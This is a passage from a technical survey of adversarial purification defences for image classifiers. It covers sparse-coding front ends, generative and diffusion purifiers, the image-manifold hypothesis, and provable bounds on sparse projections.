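D3 preserves the coefficients of the atoms it selects, so a perturbation can still change them. The front end of Bakiskan and colleagues discards the sizes of the coefficients altogether. Their 2021 version takes 4×4 colour patches from a CIFAR-10 image at intervals of two pixels, which gives 225 patches of 48 numbers each. The dictionary has 500 atoms. For each patch, the front end does the following:

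1. It computes the patch's inner product with every atom.
2. It keeps the T largest in absolute value, with T = 15, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It sets any survivor below a threshold to zero and replaces the others with their signs, scaled by a fixed number for each atom.

The dictionary is learned with the usual sparse-coding objective, but the front end doesn't solve a coding problem. It needs only one layer of inner products, so it takes little compute.

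The threshold for atom d is 3ε‖d‖₁, where ε is the most an attacker can change each pixel value. The attack can change the inner product with d by at most ε‖d‖₁, so it can delete signs or add new ones but cannot turn a plus into a minus. The design is attack-agnostic in that it uses no adversarial examples, but it assumes a particular kind and size of perturbation.

A small convolutional network, the decoder, turns the signs into an array the size of the original image. Bakiskan and colleagues train it together with the classifier, using only clean images and their labels, so the array doesn't have to look like the original image.

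The four-atom example used to explain the STL also shows how the designs differ. The clean signal has coefficients (3.0, 1.2, 0.1, −0.05). Suppose D3 and the front end each keep the two largest coefficients, and the threshold for signs is 1.0. The clean outputs are then (2.8, 1.0, 0, 0) for the STL, (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) for D3 and (1, 1, 0, 0) for the front end before decoding. The table gives the distance from the clean output.

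| Perturbation | STL: soft-thresholding | D3: two largest, values kept | Front end: two largest, signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0.25, 0) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Taking signs removes the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), which the STL and D3 both let through. But (0, −0.25, 0, 0) pushes the second coefficient just below the threshold, so its sign is lost. The sign code then changes by 71% of its length, while the STL's output changes by 8%. An attacker should therefore concentrate the perturbation on coefficients close to the threshold or close to dropping out of the top T.

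An earlier version, *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020), uses randomness to make this harder. It keeps the 50 largest coefficients and then drops each with a probability of 95%, during both training and use, leaving at most 2.5 per patch on average. An atom that the attacker has pushed into the top 50 therefore has only a 5% chance of surviving the drop. To recover some of the lost accuracy, the system processes each image ten times and averages the classifier's outputs.

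This discards much more than the 2021 version does. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images falls from 93% without a defence to 80%, compared with 85% for the 2021 design, which has no random step. Bakiskan and colleagues also trained a decoder to reproduce the input image, then separately trained a classifier on the decoder's output. Clean accuracy was again 80%, so the loss seems to come from the encoder. Removing the requirement that the output resemble the input did not recover the lost accuracy.

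### Units that inhibit one another

Another way to compute a sparse code is the Locally Competitive Algorithm (LCA), a model of the primary visual cortex in which artificial neurons suppress others that respond to similar patterns. Teti and colleagues used it as the first layer of image classifiers in 2022 and called these networks LCANets. *LCANets++* (Dibbo, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes the layer and extends the design to several sparse layers.

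Each unit stands for one filter at one position. It has an internal potential M and an output C, which is the potential after soft-thresholding by λ. The potentials change over time according to

dM/dt = (1/γ) · (D − M − C ∗ S + C).

D measures how well each filter matches the input, S holds the inner products between filters, ∗ is convolution, and γ sets the speed. The term C ∗ S suppresses units whose filters resemble those of active units. The final C cancels each unit's suppression of itself.

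Suppose two atoms of length 1 have an inner product of 0.8, the input equals the first atom, and the threshold λ is 0.2. The matches are then 1.0 and 0.8. Without competition, both units would be active, with outputs of 0.8 and 0.6. With competition, the first unit settles at an output of 0.8 and lowers the potential of the second to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is below the threshold, so the second unit outputs zero. The front end of Bakiskan and colleagues has no such competition and would usually keep both atoms.

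The STL would produce the same settled code if it used the same filters and the same λ. When the potentials stop changing, M − C equals D − C ∗ S, the inner product of each atom with the part of the input that the code does not reconstruct. Soft-thresholding makes the absolute value of M − C exactly λ for an active unit and at most λ for a silent one. These conditions define the minimum of the sparse-coding problem.

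The STL gives the classifier a rebuilt image, while an LCANet gives it the code itself. Dibbo and colleagues say that passing on the code makes LCANets more effective against perturbations, but they do not compare them with a version that rebuilds the input. Skipping the reconstruction cannot remove any more information, because anyone with the code and the filters can compute the rebuilt image.

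LCANets++ replaces later convolutional layers with sparse layers too, and puts a normalization layer between them to stop the signal from becoming too sparse. Dibbo and colleagues tested this on recordings of three spoken words, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would work on photographs.

### Networks that have learned what images look like

A dictionary describes local patterns, while a generative model (a network that learns the distribution of its training images) can in principle also represent how the parts of an image fit together. Early purifiers used three kinds of model.

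MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, as Gu and Rigazio had done. An autoencoder trained on clean images should reconstruct familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. MagNet therefore rejects any input that is too far from its reconstruction, and otherwise passes the reconstruction to the classifier.

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues (2018), uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from those that come before it in a fixed order. Multiplying these predictions gives a probability for the whole image. PixelDefend looks for a more probable image near the input by going through the values in order and setting each one to

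x*ᵢ = the value v with the highest p(v | x*₁, …, x*ᵢ₋₁), subject to |v − xᵢ| ≤ ε_defend.

The search is greedy because it never revises an earlier value. The limit ε_defend keeps the output close to the input, but it also prevents PixelDefend from undoing any change larger than ε_defend. PixelDefend has to process the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image one after another.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues (2018), uses the generator G from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. For each input x, the defence searches for

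z* = the z that minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

and gives the classifier G(z*) instead of x. The search uses gradient descent from several random starting points, since the problem has many local minima.

Of these designs, Defense-GAN comes closest to projecting an image onto a manifold. The STL can output any image if the input contains it strongly enough, whereas Defense-GAN can only output images that its generator can produce. This excludes many perturbations, but it also excludes any real photograph that the generator cannot reproduce. GANs often fail to cover the full variety of their training data, a problem known as mode collapse. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) name it in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* as one reason earlier generative purifiers performed worse than adversarial training.

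### Adding noise and removing it

Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. Such a model learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in many small steps. DiffPure doesn't start from pure noise. It first mixes the attacked image x_a with random Gaussian noise n,

x_noisy = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · n,

and then runs the model's denoising steps to get back to a clean image. In each step, a network estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable, and the sampler moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise. The number α depends on the diffusion time t*, which is the main setting. A longer time means a smaller α and more noise.

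Nie and colleagues did not train DiffPure on attacks or retrain the classifier. The choice of t* is a compromise, much like the choice of λ in the STL, because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content that determines the label.

The first of two theoretical results supporting DiffPure shows that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. Their difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The result holds for any attack, including one designed against DiffPure, but it doesn't establish how much noise is enough.

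Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.06. With α = 0.9, the noise added to each value has a standard deviation of 0.32, five times the size of that change. But if an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by this amount, the whole perturbation has a length of about 3.5. Along its direction, the clean and attacked images are still about ten standard deviations apart after the noise is added. Noise at this level therefore doesn't erase the perturbation by itself. The denoising network has to remove it, and the network may preserve a perturbation that resembles real image content.

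The second result limits the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + √(1/α − 1) · C + γ · C_s,

where δ is the perturbation, C grows with the number of pixel values, γ grows with t*, and C_s limits the size of the network's estimates. Nie and colleagues use this to argue against too much noise, since the second and third terms grow with t*. The formula does not show that purification works, because it includes the whole length of the perturbation and is smallest with no purification at all. It is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image and α = 0.9, the second term alone is at least 26, about the length of a typical image. The case for DiffPure has to rest on experiments.

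Later designs adjust the denoising. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) explains that GDMP adds noise gradually and then steers the denoising with an extra signal, called guidance. MimicDiffusion uses guidance based on Manhattan (ℓ1) distance to imitate the path that a clean image would have taken. Guidance taken from the attacked image, the only image the defender has, may bring back part of the perturbation along with the detail. *Purify++* (2023) instead combines a better diffusion model with more efficient sampling and tighter control of the randomness.

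### Making diffusion faster

Diffusion purifiers are slow because they run a network many times in sequence. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, report about 53 seconds per image for DiffPure and 43 for GDMP. Their purifier, also called DBLP, takes about 0.2 seconds, and OSCP, another 2025 design, takes about 0.8.

DBLP is based on a consistency model, a network that learns to jump from any point on the denoising path straight to its end. It works on a compressed version of the image produced by a separate encoder. Huang and colleagues train the network to recover clean compressed images from versions containing both Gaussian noise and an adversarial perturbation. When purifying an image, DBLP also computes outlines of the objects in it at several levels of blur, and uses these to restore detail that would otherwise be lost in so few denoising steps.

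Unlike DiffPure, DBLP is not attack-agnostic, because its training perturbations come from PGD attacks of size 4/255 on a ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ℓ∞ attacks a "seen threat" and that access to the target classifier makes their method comparable to adversarial training. DBLP gains most of its speed from the consistency model, which does not itself require adversarial examples. An attack-agnostic version might therefore be nearly as fast, but Huang and colleagues do not test one.

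They also compare purified images with clean ones using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 24.1 decibels for DiffPure and 26.0 for DBLP. These correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 16/255 and 13/255 per pixel value, while their default attack on ImageNet changes no value by more than 4/255. Like D3, both purifiers change the image more than the attack does. The purifiers can still work with an existing classifier, probably because their outputs look like ordinary photographs, whereas D3 leaves visible traces of its patches.

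### Comparing the designs

The table includes the STL for comparison. The amount of computation given for D3 is an estimate for a 224×224 colour image with 16×16 patches, without the random step. Huang and colleagues reported the times in seconds, which depend on the hardware.

| Design | What it learns | Must the output resemble the input? | Classifier retrained? | Random? | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
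| STL | 64 filters for each cluster, and an autoencoder that chooses the cluster | Yes | Optional, but improves accuracy | No | Repeated optimization steps over all feature maps |
| D3 | A dictionary of 10,000 to 40,000 atoms for each round | Yes | Yes | Optional | 90 to 430 billion multiplications |
| Mitro and colleagues' dictionary | Atoms for 8×8 patches | Yes | No | No | A greedy search for every patch |
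| Sign front end, 2020 | 500 atoms and a decoder | No | Yes, together with the decoder | Yes | Ten passes through the whole system |
| Sign front end, 2021 | 500 atoms and a decoder | No | Yes, together with the decoder | No | One pass |
| LCANets and LCANets++ | Filters for each sparse layer | No, the classifier receives the code | Yes | No | Repeated updates until each sparse layer settles |
| MagNet | Autoencoders | Yes | No | Optional choice between autoencoders | One pass through an autoencoder, plus the checks for rejection |
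| PixelDefend | A PixelCNN | Yes, within a fixed distance | No | No | One prediction after another for every pixel value |
| Defense-GAN | A generator | Yes, as far as the generator allows | Optional | Random starting points | Many gradient steps from each starting point |
| DiffPure | A diffusion model | Only through the noisy starting image | No | Yes | About 53 seconds |
| DBLP | A fast diffusion model, trained on attacked images | Yes | No | Yes | About 0.2 seconds |

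A purifier is easier to use with an existing classifier if its output must resemble its input. But this resemblance also suits the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. This approximation is less suitable for the sign front end, whose decoder can produce an array that looks nothing like the input.

Sun and colleagues avoided a neural network for the projection because they worried that an attacker could fool the network itself. That worry still applies to diffusion models. Their view that generative models were not expressive enough for anything beyond small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 is now out of date, since Nie and colleagues have run DiffPure on ImageNet and on large photographs of faces. The view was reasonable in 2018, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shared it.

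Sun and colleagues also apply their argument for a small dictionary to D3, which uses 10,000 to 40,000 patches. They add that D3's atoms are less expressive than their own 64 filters, which makes the rebuilt images less sharp, and that D3 reconstructs small images such as those in CIFAR-10 poorly. The results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues partly support the argument about dictionary size, since smaller dictionaries generally made D3 more robust and less accurate on clean images. But they give a different explanation, which is that atoms in a smaller dictionary are further apart, so a perturbation is less likely to change which atoms are chosen.

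Comparing the STL's 64 filters with D3's 10,000 or more atoms is also misleading. It understates the size of D3, which has a dictionary of that size for each round and so holds between 40,000 and 200,000 atoms in total. It also overlooks that the STL can place each filter at every position, which gives it about 21 coefficients for every number in the image. One D3 dictionary has between 13 and 52 atoms for every number in a 16×16 colour patch, so it is similar in size to the STL relative to its input. D3 restricts its output mainly by allowing only four or five atoms per patch, whereas the STL has no such limit and relies on smooth filters and the penalty on their coefficients.

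## Whether adversarial examples lie off the image manifold

The STL, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean images in different ways, but the same argument lies behind all of them:

1. Natural images lie near a low-dimensional set, the image manifold.
2. Adversarial examples lie off that set.
3. Moving an attacked image back to the set restores the original's label.

Sun and colleagues argue that adversarial examples usually fall outside the image manifold because they are fabricated, and that a network trained on natural images may therefore place them far from the originals in its internal features. They acknowledge that nobody can write down the true manifold, so they build an approximate one. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) still uses this argument. It divides purifiers into those that project an image onto a manifold and those that move it to where natural images are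 more densely packed, and proposes a method that does both.

### How near natural images are to a low-dimensional set

The usual evidence that images lie near a low-dimensional set is that they compress well. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) trained autoencoders that compress each image to k numbers and reconstruct it from them, so the possible outputs form a k-dimensional set. They used 16 numbers for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, 128 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, and 3,584 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, or about 2% to 4% of the original size. The autoencoders for photographs covered only two classes each (planes and cars for CIFAR-10, goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet), so a set covering every class would presumably need more dimensions.

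For purification, however, "near" must be judged against the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between a clean image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the average length of a PGD perturbation that changed the label (about 0.30). Shamir and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would correspond to a distance of 0.55 if it is an average over pixel values. This conflicts with the figure of 7.88, but even 0.55 is larger than the average perturbation. A better model would reconstruct images more closely, although the diffusion purifiers described earlier also change images more than the attack does.

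### The direction of an attack

PixelDefend is based on the claim, as Athalye and colleagues summarize it, that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions of the data distribution. Hoang and colleagues report a similar pattern with a newer kind of model. They add noise to an image, have the model remove it and measure the error, which tends to be larger for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial images had abnormally large variance along some principal components, the directions along which a collection of images varies most.

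None of this quite shows that adversarial images lie off the image manifold, because a PixelCNN gives every possible image some probability, and ordinary random noise also makes an image less probable. Findings from the attacks measured may also not generalize to other attacks. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, point out that the statistics of perturbations depend on how the attacker constructs them, and that overlooking this has led to many false claims about detecting attacks.

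Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this more directly on a manifold they knew exactly. They used a program with a few parameters to shift, scale, shear and rotate the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so they could search those parameters for the legitimate image closest to an attacked one. The closest image was almost always the original, which means that the attacked image was about as far from the manifold as the perturbation was long. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours. They concluded that ordinary attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles.

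Adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but this is less informative than it sounds, because in a high-dimensional space almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional set. A random vector in n dimensions has about √(k/n) of its length along a given k-dimensional set. With the letter and font fixed, the synthetic set has six dimensions out of 784, so a random perturbation would have only about 9% of its length along it. For the 50 neighbours on EMNIST the figure is 25%, and 97% of the length is still perpendicular, because the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole length.

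Shamir and colleagues compared their attacks with chance. The table converts their average ratios into shares of the perturbation's length. It also shows how far an attack had to move an image when they restricted every step to directions along the manifold.

| Dataset | Share of length along the set, random perturbation | Share of length along the set, PGD perturbation | Share of the effect on the classifier's scores due to that part | Distance needed when the attack stays along the set |
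|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14% | 27% | 8% | 3.6 times the unrestricted distance |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 18% | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 15% | 18% | 2% | 5.7 times |

The attack was closer to perpendicular than a random vector only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The small effect of the part of the attack along the set isn't independent evidence either. A classifier is almost linear close to an image, and if an attack follows the gradient of a linear function, each part's share of the effect is the square of its share of the length. This predicts shares of 7%, 3% and 3%, about the same as the measured values.

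Ordinary attacks do move images off these sets, but mostly because nearly all directions lead off them. This still helps a defender, because an exact projection onto these sets would remove most of a perturbation computed against the undefended classifier.

### Adversarial examples on the set itself

An attacker can also stay on the set deliberately. Stutz and colleagues encoded an image as a short code z and, instead of changing pixels, searched for a change ζ to the code:

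maximize over ζ: loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3,

where dec is the decoder that turns codes into images. Every candidate is then an image that the decoder can produce. Where they had to learn the set, they trained a separate decoder for each class. Otherwise the search might turn a 5 into a real 6, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold for every dataset they tried, though these were significantly harder to obtain than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful, such as an 8 losing its tail. More training data made on-manifold attacks less successful but barely affected ordinary attacks, so they regard on-manifold adversarial examples as plain generalization errors. If they are right, even a perfect projection onto the manifold would leave a classifier with errors that better training can reduce.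 The evidence is strongest for letters and digits. On photographs of faces, their decoders were poor and most of the examples looked unrealistic.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found errors on the data manifold itself in a mathematical problem. Their network had to classify points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, moving the point back onto its sphere after every step. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Projecting inputs onto the spheres would not remove these errors, because the misclassified points already lie on them.

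They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier. If it labels a fraction p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a small cap of errors around one pole reaches close to most points.

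The spheres are a counterexample to the idea that adversarial examples must lie off the data, but they are a poor model of an image manifold. A sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, and the attack found no errors in experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar limit could explain errors on MNIST. They constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of digits and was 6.59 away on average. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than the geometry required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, leaves open whether real data have enough low-dimensional structure to escape the limit.

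### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues accept that attacks leave the manifold, but explain differently why this fools the network. In their dimpled manifold model, the decision boundary lies almost flat against the whole image manifold, rather than standing like a wall between the classes, as people often imagine. Training first pulls the boundary close to the manifold, then forms shallow dimples in it so that it passes just under the images of one class and just over those of the other. The shortest way across the boundary is straight off the manifold, which is why perturbations are tiny and do not resemble the target class.

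They could watch this happen in toy problems with two or three dimensions, but on CIFAR-10 they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. That distance fell during the first few epochs and then stopped falling, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that networks develop large gradients perpendicular to the manifold, but the measured gradients were hardly more perpendicular than random vectors.

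The model predicts that an exact projection would help, but only to a limited extent. The attacker would have to move along the set, which raises the average distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.30 to 1.87. The larger of Sun and colleagues' two settings, a relative ℓ2 size of 0.08, corresponds to a length of about 2.2 under the brightness assumption used earlier. Even a perfect projector would therefore leave many of these planes and cars open to attack, although some changes of that size may start to alter what the picture shows.

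An inexact projection is riskier, because it can leave an image 0.3 off the manifold, which can be enough to cross the decision boundary. Putting the STL in front of an existing CIFAR-10 classifier lowered clean accuracy by nine percentage points, and retraining recovered most of the loss. Inexact projection may explain both results, since the retrained boundary has its dimples around the rebuilt images. But the new boundary presumably lies as close to those images as the old one did to the originals. The STL can output any image, so its output can still move off whatever manifold the rebuilt images occupy.

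In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) attribute the problem to the classifier's own categories. The inputs that a network confidently labels "cat" include some that look like noise to a person. They argue that the set of all these inputs has so many dimensions, and fills so much of the input space, that every image lies very close to it, and that the same is true for every other class. If so, a purifier can help only by keeping those inputs away from the classifier. However, high dimension alone does not make a set close to every image. For example, each half of a room is three-dimensional, but someone standing against one wall is still far from the other half.

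### Whether attacks add mainly fine detail

The STL's smooth filters help most if attacks add mainly high-frequency patterns, as Sun and colleagues suppose. Yin and colleagues tested whether they do by running PGD on CIFAR-10 networks and splitting the perturbations into frequencies. For a normally trained network, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies. Natural images are concentrated at low frequencies, so the perturbations contain relatively more fine detail than natural images do, but still plenty of coarse detail. A filter that keeps the lowest 15×15 of the 32×32 frequencies would keep 22% of an evenly spread perturbation's squared length, and so 47% of its length.

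For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies, as in natural images. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, likewise found that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on its dataset, training method and architecture. The frequency content of a perturbation therefore depends partly on the network under attack. A classifier retrained on the STL's smoothed images probably relies more on coarse patterns, and more of an attack computed against it would then pass through the layer.

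The norm used for the perturbation budget also matters. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, however unimportant that value is, and Shamir and colleagues explain that this makes ℓ∞ perturbations look like uniform noise. Their ℓ2 perturbations follow the object's outline.

Removing fine detail is a weak defence. Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns to images and found that the normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. These patterns were large (an ℓ2 length of 4 on CIFAR-10) but were not optimized against the network. Yin and colleagues expect that an attacker who searched only the low frequencies would find errors easily, but they did not test this. They also trained a network with the 15×15 filter applied to its inputs. Its accuracy on images with shot noise, a random grain, was 74%, compared with 68% for the normal network and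 92% for one trained on noisy images.

### Why returning to the set need not restore the label

Suppose that the clean image x lies exactly on the set, that the attacked image x′ is within ε of it, and that the purifier finds π(x′), the point of the set nearest to x′. Since x is itself on the set, π(x′) can be no further from x′ than x is. Therefore

‖π(x′) − x‖₂ ≤ ‖π(x′) − x′‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 2ε.

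A perfect projection can leave the image twice as far from the original as the attack did. If all cats lay on one line and all dogs on a parallel line at a distance of 1, projection would return a cat pushed 0.4 towards the dogs to its original position. But it would move a cat pushed 0.6 the rest of the way and turn it into a dog. Projecting onto a single flat subspace avoids this because it never lengthens a perturbation, but it also leaves any perturbation within the subspace unchanged.

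Real photographs do not lie exactly on the set. If a clean image is at a distance r from it, the same reasoning only guarantees that the projections of the clean and attacked images are within 2ε + 2r of each other. If r is near the CIFAR-10 autoencoder's 7.88, this bound is too loose to be useful.

Stutz and colleagues' finding that the nearest legitimate letter was almost always the original does not fill this gap. They held the letter and font at their true values during the search, which was reasonable for measuring distance to the manifold but meant that the search could never return a different letter. A defender doesn't know the class in advance and has to search every class.

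Hoang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the model, that their method, PurSAMERE, recovers a local peak of the model's probability density as the noise shrinks. They expect classifiers to be more accurate near such peaks, but they do not prove that the peak has the same label as the original image.

An attacker who knows the purifier can look for a point on the set that the classifier gets wrong, then for an input within the budget that the purifier maps to that point. If the purifier leaves points on the set unchanged, any misclassified point on the set that lies within the budget is itself such an input. The attacker can also exploit inaccuracies in a learned purifier. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend together with its classifier and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, compared with the 46% originally claimed for the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

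Sun and colleagues report that the clean and attacked versions of an image usually lie close together in their autoencoder's features, but they give no figures. Judging this would require comparing the distance between the two versions with the distance between images of different classes.

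## What can be proved about sparse projections

The geometry of images gives no general reason why a projection should restore the right label. Researchers have proved narrower results about sparse codes, mostly for simple classifiers and under strong assumptions. These results depend on how a sparse code or reconstruction changes when the input changes slightly.

### The derivative of a sparse reconstruction

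Suppose the STL keeps its filters fixed and has coded an image x. Let S be the support, D_S the table of atoms in it, α_S their coefficients and σ the signs of those coefficients, each 1 or −1. At the minimum of the coding problem, the inner product of each active atom with the leftover x − T(x) is λ times the sign of its coefficient:

D_Sᵀ(x − D_S α_S) = λσ.

If no active atom is a combination of the others, the coefficients are

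α_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀx − λσ),

and the rebuilt image is

T(x) = D_S α_S = P_S x − λD_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹σ, where P_S = D_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ.

The matrix P_S is the orthogonal projector onto the span of the active atoms, which is the set of all images that those atoms can combine to make. The other term is the shrinkage from the four-atom example, and it is constant while the support and signs stay the same. For a perturbation v that leaves them unchanged,

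T(x + v) − T(x) = P_S v.

The derivative of the reconstruction is therefore P_S, so the reconstruction removes any perturbation orthogonal to the span. A perturbation inside the span moves the input and the output equally. This leaves the difference between them unchanged, so no new atom can enter, and the perturbation passes in full until it drives an active coefficient to zero.

Larger perturbations can change the support several times, but the output still can't move further than the input. On the straight line from x to x + v, the reconstruction changes continuously, and on each stretch with a fixed support its derivative is an orthogonal projector, which never lengthens anything. Therefore

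‖T(x + v) − T(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₂

for a perturbation of any size. This is a real guarantee for the STL, provided that it solves the coding problem exactly and uses one dictionary. If a classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance R of T(x), then the layer and classifier together give the same label to every image within R of x. The layer preserves the classifier's robustness around the rebuilt image, but this argument does not show that it adds any.

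A perturbation can change the code more than it changes the image. Suppose the active atoms are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The perturbation (0, 0.1, 0) lies in their span and changes the reconstruction by 0.1, but it changes the coefficients by −0.075 and 0.125, a distance of 0.146. Guarantees for classifiers that work on the code therefore include a term for how much the atoms overlap.

### Counting the attacker's dimensions

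As long as D3 selects the same atoms for a patch, its output for that patch can vary only within the span of those atoms. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure robustness by the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label. They argue from this restriction that robustness can ideally improve by a factor of √(d/m) if the purifier confines the attacker to m of the image's d dimensions.

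The factor √(d/m) is easiest to see when the boundary between two labels is flat. An attacker who can move in all d dimensions takes the shortest route, along the direction w perpendicular to the boundary. An attacker confined to an m-dimensional subspace can use only the projection of w onto that subspace. If w points in a random direction, its projection has about √(m/d) of its length, so the attacker has to move about √(d/m) times as far to cross the boundary.

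But a trained classifier's w is not random. Fine-tuning on rebuilt images presumably makes the classifier rely on the directions that D3 preserves. If w lay entirely inside the subspace, the factor would be 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the factor from earlier work by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, and note that it requires regularity conditions.

For non-overlapping patches of P×P pixels, each represented by κ atoms, m is κd/P² and the factor is P/√κ, which is 8 when P = 16 and κ = 4. D3's patches overlap, so its real factor is smaller. The table counts the dimensions for one channel of a 224×224 image, which has 50,176 pixel values.

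| Overlap | Patches | Dimensions, at most | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 784 | 8.0 |
| 50%, used for some of the tuning | 729 | 2,916 | 4.1 |
| 75%, used in the main experiments | 2,809 | 11,236 | 2.1 |

If each atom covers all three colour channels, every factor is √3 times as large, and the first and last become 13.9 and 3.7. The number of dimensions may be lower than the maximum, since neighbouring patches can vary in the same directions. But counting dimensions alone supports an improvement by a factor of only about 2 per channel, and only if the boundary is suitably oriented.

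The argument also does not cover attacks that change which atoms are selected. If two atoms match a patch almost equally well, a tiny perturbation can switch D3 from one to the other, making the output jump. The STL's reconstruction cannot jump like this while its dictionary stays the same.

### Wavelet front ends

In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) analysed a simpler purifier. It expresses an image of N pixels in an orthonormal wavelet basis and keeps only the K coefficients with the largest absolute values. The linear classifier takes the inner product of the image with weights w and compares it with a threshold. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε.

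Without the front end, the best attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and it changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. This sum grows with the number of pixels, which is why many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. With the front end, only the projection of the perturbation onto the K retained wavelets reaches the classifier, as long as the perturbation does not change which wavelets those are. Marzi and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same if

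smallest retained coefficient / ε > 2 · (largest ℓ1 length of any wavelet).

The estimate of the benefit assumes that the weights are independent random numbers with mean and median zero. If the attacker ignores the front end, the front end reduces the change in score to about K/N of its original size. If the attacker knows about the front end, the best perturbation follows the signs of the projected weights instead. The fraction that remains is then larger than K/N by a factor that grows slowly with N, if the wavelets are localized.

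How much of its effect an informed attack keeps depends on the ℓ1 length of the wavelets. Suppose the weights are Gaussian, the retained wavelets do not overlap, and each is spread evenly over 16 pixels, which gives it an ℓ1 length of 4. If K/N is 2%, an uninformed attack keeps about 2% of its effect and an informed one about 8%.

These predictions average over random classifiers, which raises the same objection as for D3. Marzi and colleagues retrain the classifier on images that have passed through the front end, so its weights should favour the wavelets that digits use. The predictions also depend on a clean image having exactly K non-zero coefficients, which is only approximately true of real digits.

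The front end did very well in their test of telling handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST with 2% of the coefficients retained. Their ε of 0.25 applies to pixel values from −1 to 1. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) reports the same results with ε = 0.12 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Even on that scale, the perturbation budget is large, at about 32 of 255 brightness steps.

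| Attack on 3s and 7s | Without front end | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Ignores the front end | 0% | 97.31% |
| Accounts for the front end | 0% | 94.62% |

The group extends the argument to neural networks by using the fact that a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged) is linear as long as no unit switches between the two states. Small steps should switch few units, so the analysis for linear classifiers should apply approximately. But an attack can also exploit the switching, and the analysis doesn't limit how much this changes the network's scores.

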